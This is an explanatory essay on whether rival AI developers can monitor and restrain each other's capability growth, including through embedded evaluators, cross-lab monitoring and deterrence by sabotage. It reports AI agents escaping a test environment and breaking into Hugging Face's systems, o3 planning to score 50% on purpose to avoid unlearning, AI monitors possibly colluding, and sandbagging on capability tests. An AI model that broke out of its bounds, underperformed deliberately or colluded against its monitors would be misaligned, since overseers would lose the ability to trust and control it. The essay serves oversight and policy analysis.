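# Can Competing AI Developers Police Each Other's Capability Growth?

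## What policing a rival's capability growth would require

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) makes Grok, and Meta has advanced models of its own. These companies compete hard for customers, engineers and computing power, so each has reasons to watch the others. In 2026, several of them began to talk openly about slowing down, which raised the practical question of whether watching each other could also serve the public by catching or discouraging a sudden leap in capability at one company.

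A capability jump occurs when the abilities of a developer's best model improve much faster than the recent trend. That model may not be publicly available, because developers use new models inside the company before releasing them (internal deployment) and never release some of them. For example, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A rival that could see only Anthropic's public products would have learned of this when Anthropic chose to announce it.

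### Recursive self-improvement

Jumps in capability can come from a bigger data center or a clever idea. The kind that worries developers most would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building their more capable successors. A model helps its developer write code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and that model helps more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for the end point of this process, a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. The company wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

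Anthropic reports having come a good part of the way toward automating AI development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and it cautions against reading the 52-fold result as a speedup of real training. Humans still mostly choose what to work on. At 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.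 Speeding up one part of a process also tends to move the bottleneck elsewhere, which at Anthropic has meant to the humans who review code. Using AI to develop AI could therefore make progress accelerate out of control, or speed it up considerably before it slows.

Other developers worry about being unable to catch up. In an ordinary software market, a firm that falls six months behind can copy the leader and close the gap. But if the leader's model is also doing the leader's research, the gap may widen while the other firm copies. The public's worry is that laws, security work and safety research all move at roughly human speed. Part of the danger is misalignment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a system's goals or behavior diverging from what its developers intended, possibly in ways that stay hidden until the system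 gets more autonomy. Anthropic raises the possibility that small faults like these compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

### Four tasks, and what makes each one credible

Policing a rival requires agreeing on what counts as a violation, detecting violations, proving them to others, and penalizing the violator. A scheme can succeed at any one of these tasks and still fail at the others. People also want such a scheme to be "credible", which means something different for each task.

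Rivals would first have to agree on what to limit, which is hard because capability, unlike speed, has no single unit. It could be measured by the compute (computing work) used to train a model, the model's scores on some set of tests, its time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time), or the share of a developer's research that AI carries out. A cap on training compute would miss a jump that came from a better algorithm. A cap on test scores would encourage sandbagging, which is showing less capability in a test than the model has. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A company should be able to tell beforehand whether it is over the limit, and should not be able to change the limit afterwards. Even a company's own rules can fail to meet this standard.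 After a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, several outside experts told Fortune that the company may have crossed the "critical" threshold in its own safety policy, at which it had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had.

Detection depends on timing as much as on the ability to observe violations. The detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by others, and how short it must be depends on how quickly the violation produces an advantage. A three-month lag is fine if the advantage takes three years to build, but far too long if a model can help build its successor in that time. Detection is credible when a company tempted to cheat expects to be discovered before it has secured the gains. Anthropic thinks AI is a hard case by the standards of arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo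 and the inputs have many innocent uses. This admission deserves some weight because it weakens the case for the verifiable pause that Anthropic argues for in the same essay.

A developer that learns of a rival's capability growth, perhaps from a new hire or a product that seems too good, still has to convince others. Its accusation is suspect because it gains if people believe it, and supporting the claim may mean revealing a source or exposing the rival's trade secrets. Proof is credible when it would persuade someone with nothing to gain from the outcome. This is roughly the difference between detection and verification. Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping to an agreement, and Anthropic treats it as a higher standard than the ability to detect.

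Policing a rival would also require a way to punish it. Competitors have some ways to hurt one another. They can go public, go to court or withhold business. Anthropic, for example, is a major customer of Musk's for data-center capacity (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). They can also drop their own restraint and race. A threat is credible only if the company making it would carry it out despite the harm to itself. Resuming the race is the most credible threat but probably the worst one to have to carry out, since it would end the slowdown that the policing was meant to protect.

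### Who does the watching

In peer policing, competitors monitor one another's conduct and penalize violators themselves. Google, for example, would check on Meta. Under self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. An outside audit brings in someone who doesn't compete with the company and who can examine and report but usually can't punish. A government regulator can punish violators and demand documents. These terms are sometimes confused in practice. President Trump praised the "self-policing" of the companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, which amount to self-regulation with an outside audit.

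The same party need not do all four tasks. Rivals might, for instance, be the first to notice a jump in capability and then hand the matter to an auditor or a court. So competitors might still be useful for detecting jumps even if they would be poor judges of what they found.

"Rivals watching each other" can also mean two different things. Companies can watch other companies, as when staff at OpenAI study what Anthropic ships, whom it hires and how much compute it buys. Or one company's AI systems can watch another's, as when a developer has a competitor's model check the activity logs of the developer's own AI agents for signs of trouble. A company that sees a violation may keep quiet to protect its revenue. A model has no revenue to protect, but it sees only what it is shown, it can be fooled, and it might collude with the system it is supposed to check. Commercial rivalry between two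 firms does not by itself make their models rivals, so that claim would need separate evidence.

### Why no firm slows alone

Developers explain their reluctance to slow down with the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing, which means limiting how fast their capabilities grow. The numbers rank the outcomes for each company, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

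| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A races** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. Axios applied the same logic to countries as well as companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned this way when he ruled out an American pause because "the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

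Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, rejects this excuse. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) quotes him as writing: "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that nothing prevents it. Anthropic concedes that one developer could pause immediately, but says this would mostly change who is in front. Companies do accept small delays on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. The dilemma arises when a slowdown is long enough for a company to lose its lead.

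Policing is supposed to change the payoffs. For illustration, the payoffs here are amounts of money. If B paces, A gains 1 by racing. If violators face a penalty of 3, but rivals detect only half of all violations and can prove only half of those they detect, the expected penalty is 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, so A still gains by racing. If rivals could prove every violation they detected, the expected penalty would be 1.5, and A would lose by racing. The factors multiply, so even a very large penalty does not deter violations that rivals cannot detect or cannot prove.

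The table may also be wrong. An executive who believes that racing ahead alone could end in disaster for everyone, their own company included, would swap the 4 and the 3. Pacing then becomes A's best reply to a B that paces, and A mainly needs assurance that B is really doing it. Good verification would matter much more than punishment. Under the original ranking, assurance achieves nothing by itself, because A would race even if it were certain that B was pacing. Public statements by developers in 2026 mostly fit the swapped ranking (Anthropic, for example, expects that it would slow down if the others verifiably did). But a company with the original ranking would have every reason to say the same thing, so the statements don't show which ranking developers actually hold.

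### How the question became practical in 2026

On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause that would let developers verify each other's restraint. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

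A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading developers published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories cite the developers' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and warn that capability may then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the means of slowing the whole frontier do not exist. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, only that the U.S. government support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

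The open letter drew 1,134 signatures on its first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from that day, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, nearly a quarter of the total. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, when the programmer Simon Willison cited it. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Still, signers were a small minority of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts that puts them at about 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

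Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that acceleration may at some point be so high that the world needs to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the U.S. government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom."

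The statement gives competing developers little to do to police each other. The signatories name no threshold, inspector or penalty, and they take the problem to a government. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked with many of them, told Fortune that the companies want the option to slow down later, with support from a third party when the time comes. But one prominent signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. He also said he had signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. The statement could plausibly achieve that modest aim just by existing, since a company that privately wants to slow down learns that many people at its competitors want the option too. However,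 the company still can't tell from the statement whether those competitors would honor an agreement.

On September 4 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the developers to agree on a framework for pacing, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (New York State Assembly, 2026). On September 12 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability growth. The four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On September 18 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On September 29 six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026)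 lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was not a response to any specific incident.

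## The view that rivals keep each other in check

If Anthropic announces that it has delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, employees of OpenAI and Google are probably the outsiders best able to judge whether that is true. They train similar models on similar chips and know how long a training run takes and roughly what it costs. A government inspector would have to learn all this, most likely by hiring people from the same few companies.

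A regulator can lose its funding or its director, but a company that fears falling behind will study its rivals for as long as it is in business. Recursive self-improvement could put a leader out of reach, so each developer has reason to spot it early in a rival and to object loudly. Developers also own models of roughly comparable ability, which they could use to test a rival's product or to read its AI agents' logs faster than any human team. A developer that won over a regulator would find it harder to win over several competitors who all gain from its embarrassment.

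A company that is behind mainly wants to catch up. It can do that by exposing the leader, but copying the leader is usually more profitable. Companies' curiosity about their competitors therefore won't keep those competitors in check without some further arrangement. Proposals for one differ on whether AI systems, states or companies would do the watching.

### Many AI systems checking one another

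K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a detailed case for using AI systems to check other AI systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, addresses the familiar worry that humans couldn't check the answers of a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, and that a second AI brought in to check them might collude with the first. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile and that designers can make it more so. His argument concerns "oracles", systems that answer questions and do not act on their own. His later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists six conditions that make collusion easier, six opposite conditions that make it harder, and ordinary design choices that create the latter six.

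| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| A plot that works even if some refuse to join | A plot that fails unless all join | Use varied critics, any one of which could expose a deception |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Give proposers and critics conflicting objectives |
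| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Connect systems only where the task requires it |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others mostly can't observe | Use fixed models that carry no history from one problem to the next |
| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | Ignorance of them | Give each system only the information its task needs |

Having many critics helps most when they differ from one another. Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of reporting a deception, independently of the others. The deception goes unreported 90% of the time with one critic, about 35% with ten, and about 4% with thirty. But if the thirty critics are copies of one model, they will tend to all report it or all stay silent, and the chance that it goes unreported rises back toward 90%.

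Drexler would build whole organizations on this principle so that nobody has to trust any single AI system. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find fault with them. Humans would choose a plan, specialized agents would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would monitor the work and report to humans.

One objection is that very capable systems might collude without communicating. Each could work out how the others reason, see that all of them do better by cooperating than by informing on each other, and so cooperate. Only a modest form of Drexler's claim survives this objection. He is arguing against the view that collusion is inevitable, so he needs only some arrangements that prevent it, and one that fails does not refute him. Anyone relying on the argument still has to build an arrangement that works.

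Competition between developers only partly meets Drexler's six conditions. He imagines a designer who sets all six on purpose, and a market has no such designer. Claude, Gemini and Grok have some diversity because they come from different companies, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their models are trained on much of the same public text. No one controls what information the models exchange once they are working on the open internet.

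David Brin, a science-fiction writer and futurist, reaches a similar conclusion from history. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026), he points to competition among lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists. He considers such rivalry the only method that ever tamed human predators, and he thinks AIs could hold each other accountable in the same way. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin names three requirements. The most capable AIs must be distinct individuals so that they can be rivals. They need rewards, such as memory and processor time, for exposing one another's faults. And AIs that grow while behaving well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would keep the competition fair.

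The comparison with lawyers depends on the court system around them. A lawyer can force the other side to hand over documents, and argues under rules of evidence before a judge who has no stake in the case. Without these, opposing lawyers could only accuse each other. Brin largely accepts this. He agreed with a reader of his blog who wrote that competitive games need rules and referees, and *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026) adds that competitive systems quickly fail unless somebody regulates them. He also thinks it might be hard for AIs to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. He holds that AIs can't be true rivals while a corporation controls them, and this first requirement makes the idea hard to apply to today's companies.

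### Deterrence by sabotage

Drexler and Brin say little about punishing a developer that races ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make punishment central in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

The theory is about states. If one state makes an all-out attempt to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, it could lose control of the AI, which would endanger every state, or keep control and gain power over its rivals. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. According to the theory, the first state can foresee this and so holds back.

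Rivals could escalate in stages. They would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the data center, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state could reliably protect itself. Data centers above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still get in.

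States would have to work to keep the standoff stable. Each would have to know how the others would respond, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a war. They would also have to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest doing this through inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine code on site and report only whether the facility complies.

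Very little of this carries over to companies. In the United States, hacking a competitor or stealing its trade secrets is a crime, so a company that spied and sabotaged as states do would be breaking the law from the first stage. Lawful remedies, such as lawsuits, are slow and work best once the violation is well known. Companies also have less at stake. A state may run enormous risks to avoid being dominated, while a company that falls behind can buy access to the leader's models or sell itself to the leader, and its shareholders might even profit from a sale. This makes a company's threats easier to buy off than a state's.

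Hendrycks and colleagues themselves reject a voluntary moratorium among states, partly because they expect states to break any treaty that no one threatens to enforce. If they are right, a pact among companies looks weaker still, because companies can't lawfully use force. A developer could tell its government what a rival appears to be doing. But then the government would be doing the policing, and if both companies are American, it could order the offender to stop without sabotaging anything.

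### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

Rivals have at least shown they will let each other test their products. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. It used the public API, the interface that gives outside programmers access to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the models, because these would have interfered with the tests.

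| What OpenAI tested | How | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Put a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
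| Avoiding made-up facts | Factual questions, with web browsing switched off | The Claude models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |
| Scheming, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task | 13 staged scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

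Each company benefited from the other's expertise. Anthropic said that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas," as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic had tried unusual subjects such as "Spirituality & Gratitude".

The grading went less smoothly, because the software OpenAI used to score the jailbreak answers made mistakes on every model. It made more of them on the Claude models, typically when a model refused a request indirectly. OpenAI's staff discovered this by reading many of the answers themselves, and they reported it even though the uncorrected scores made OpenAI's own models look better. A company hoping to prove a rival's violation might not have checked so carefully.

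In one of the scheming scenarios, OpenAI led o3 to believe that a high score on a test would result in "unlearning", the deliberate removal of abilities from a model. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to answer some questions wrongly so that it would score exactly 50%. OpenAI stresses that this behavior was highly atypical and that the setting was artificial. Still, a company tracking a rival's progress through test scores would have to allow for sandbagging by both the rival and its model.

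The exercise tested the behavior of models that both companies had already released. Neither company examined the other's unreleased models or training runs, or asked how much of the other's research AI was doing. They did not repeat the tests at intervals, so the exercise could not show whether growth was speeding up. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out on August 27, so Anthropic's findings described the previous generation of ChatGPT. The exercise showed that rivals can arrange access and publish unflattering results about each other, but tracking growth would require a different kind of access. Even ordinary access is easy to lose. That same August, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access because OpenAI's staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5.

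### Two proposals for closer access

Cross-lab monitoring would put a rival's model to work on a developer's most sensitive activity. Each developer would go on using its own AI for most purposes and would ask competitors' models to look out for catastrophic actions, such as an AI agent trying to escape the company's control. For two developers, A and B, it could work like this:

1. A sends its critical code to a secure server run by a third party.
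2. B sends a copy of its monitoring model to the same server, set up so that it will help only with spotting catastrophic actions.
3. A instructs B's model to flag any such action it finds.

The third party is needed because neither company wants to share its secrets with the other. B also has to be sure that A is not using the borrowed model to speed up its own research. An ordinary cloud account could not support this arrangement, because A would have to prove its compliance without revealing what its AI agents are doing. That calls for something like a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

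This sketch doesn't specify who receives the alarm. If only A does, A is still regulating itself, but with B's model. If B does too, B is policing A, and A has much more reason to be selective about what it sends to the server. Another limitation is that B's model would be looking for dangerous actions, and an AI system can become far more capable without taking any. The same setup could perhaps monitor how much of A's research its AI agents were doing, but A would have to agree to that and supply the records.

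The second proposal, internal model transparency, deals with growth more directly. As soon as a developer started using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at other frontier developers use it too. These researchers would get access through an API, as customers do, but would not get the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its training data or the methods behind it. The developer might also have to give access to trusted outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A regulation covering only American companies could impose this requirement, and a deal with China could extend it later.

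The proposal could slow the race because recursive self-improvement would stop being a private advantage. Suppose Google DeepMind is strongest at scientific AI and Anthropic at coding. Today, Anthropic can use its better coding model to help build a scientific model that beats DeepMind's. Under the proposal, DeepMind could use the same coding model with its own better scientific data and stay ahead in science. Anthropic would have paid for a tool that helps its competitor just as much. If the coding model costs 2 to develop and the lead it brings is worth 5, Anthropic gains 3 by keeping the model to itself. If everyone has the model, there is no lead, and Anthropic loses 2 unless customers make up the difference. Each developer would then prefer to let another pay for the next research tool, and all of them would invest less in such tools.

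Developers may well keep improving coding models even if the models give them no edge in research, though, because customers pay a great deal for them. In the short run the rule would probably speed up the industry, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. Any later agreement to slow down would then have to include more companies. A developer could also try to get around the rule by offering rivals a weakened version of its model or charging an absurd price. It could limit the real model to a small team and deny that this counted as internal use. Checking for such tricks would take more technical capacity than the U.S. government now has. The rule would also have required Anthropic to give competitors access to Claude Mythos while the model was finding security flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

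Internal model transparency would shorten the detection lag more than the other proposals would. Rivals could test a new model when its developer began using it, perhaps months before release, and they would have a commercial reason to test it thoroughly. They would still miss a jump in capability during training, before the developer began using the model.

### The collaboration disclosed in September 2026

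Three of the leading developers have begun working together on safety, although little is known about what the work involves. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). Lehane compared the effort to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety standards for decades. He also said that collective safety outweighed the need for an antitrust exemption, which suggests that the companies had started without one.

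Lehane is not reported to have mentioned joint tests, access to unreleased models or the exchange of data on how fast capabilities are growing. The companies might be doing some of this, or they might only be sharing information about hackers. A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a limited antitrust exemption for rivals to share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. That would cover much of what a developer learns about outsiders who misuse its models, but it doesn't obviously cover the developer's own progress in automating research. Kitson also reports that AI legislation had little chance of passing before the end of the year. Supporters of peer policing can fairly reply that this is a reason for rivals to start without waiting for the government.

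### Staying close enough to watch

All of these ideas depend on rivals staying close in capability. Drexler wants AI systems of comparable ability to criticize and monitor one another, and Brin would split up systems as they grew. The states in MAIM have to act while they still can. A borrowed monitor is useful only if it can follow what the other company's agents are doing. Internal model transparency relies least on rivals staying close on their own, since it would use the law to keep them close.

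A sudden jump in capability would undermine this assumption. If one developer improves gradually, competitors with slightly weaker models can probably still test its products and interpret its logs. After a sudden improvement, those models might be too weak for this work. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls it plausible that a single AI would pull ahead through a breakthrough and dominate its competitors, or that several AIs would jointly build a successor to pursue their combined goals. Neither outcome is certain, and a lead might grow slowly enough for others to respond. If a jump did come, rivals would have to catch it early, while their own models were still good enough to recognize it.

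## The view that only neutral inspectors can do it

A company that tests a rival's released models can miss a jump in capability for months, and if the jump is large enough, the company's own models may be too weak to measure it. Inspectors working inside the rival would avoid both problems because they could read training records during a run and ask the engineers what had surprised them. But no developer would give such access to a competitor's staff, who could take what they learned back to their employer. Some people therefore think that rivals can hold each other to limits only through a party that none of them controls.

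Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether Google is keeping to an agreed limit on training compute. Google could prove it by opening its records, but the same records would show OpenAI how Google trains its models. An inspector who builds no models has no use for that knowledge and needs to tell OpenAI only whether Google is complying. People are also more likely to believe the inspector than either company, since both companies have something to gain from being believed. But the inspector is no more credible than the companies if Google can end the inspector's contract, or if the inspector hopes to get a job there.

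Access also affects what an inspector can find. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Testing the model alone would also miss gaps in a company's procedures, such as a failure to monitor every internal use of a model. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the argument also applies to capability growth, since a jump would show up inside the company first.

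### Anthropic's condition for slowing down

In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. Until someone can verify that, the offer doesn't require Anthropic to stop building, and the company hasn't stopped, though the offer does make clear what the other developers would have to provide.

The essay says a pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which rivals would find hard to settle among themselves. A developer that is behind gains from an early pause, which stops the leader from getting further ahead, while the leader gains from a late one. Each could defend its preferred date with respectable arguments about safety, so the adjudicator should have no stake in who is ahead. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that at the time there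 was no agreed threshold for a pause and no body with the standing to call one. Anthropic planned to work on this with policymakers, researchers, civil-society groups and other AI companies over the following months.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow down without waiting for a full agreement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Pacing, as he uses the word, does not mean halting training. Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

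1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
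3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and asked governments to require the other frontier developers to do the same. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace capability growth. He adds that the steps need not come strictly in order, but an agreed limit on progress would be weak without evaluators, since each developer would have to take the others' word.

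On November 30, Amodei proposed turning the plan into law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The five principles, summarized by Parekh (*AI*, 2026), would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
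| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, who could block both releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security |

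The power to block training would make testers close to regulators. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, Parekh notes, citing Reuters. If a developer finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would remove about 16% of the time it could use each model to develop the next one. A 60-day wait would remove 67%, and a 90-day wait would remove all of it, although the developer could still use its older models.

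Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks so it has time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

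These measures are a real burden, but they don't pass the test that Anthropic set in June. Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier, and so whether the 14 days apply. It will also decide in January whether it is satisfied enough to start pretraining. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders can't tell whether a model is being used for research. Even separating safety research from capability research takes judgment, because a better way to find faults in a training run helps with both. Unlike a competitor, an evaluator who could read the usage logs and question the researchers would be able to check.

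### The White House accord

Anthropic, Meta and four other companies committed to external audits on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They also committed to internal controls, internal audits and scrutiny by the board. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as morally binding, but Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that it creates no legally binding rules. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

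If Meta skipped its external audit, the other five signatories could complain but could not sue it over the accord. None of the four layers limits how fast a company's capabilities may grow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitment to external audits is the useful part for policing growth because it gives each company a reason to let outsiders in, though what those outsiders can do depends on the terms they negotiate.

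### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and what evidence they can. Six people from METR now have employee-like access. Anthropic has given them company equipment and a place to work, and it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It cannot veto publication, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

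METR's access to non-public material has already mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found that it expressed less confidence than the public version that AI was speeding up the company's research only a little. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference.

Financial independence is a harder problem. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is funding that work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude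 Code. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. An Accenture evaluator who found problems at Anthropic would be reporting on both a client and a major supplier.

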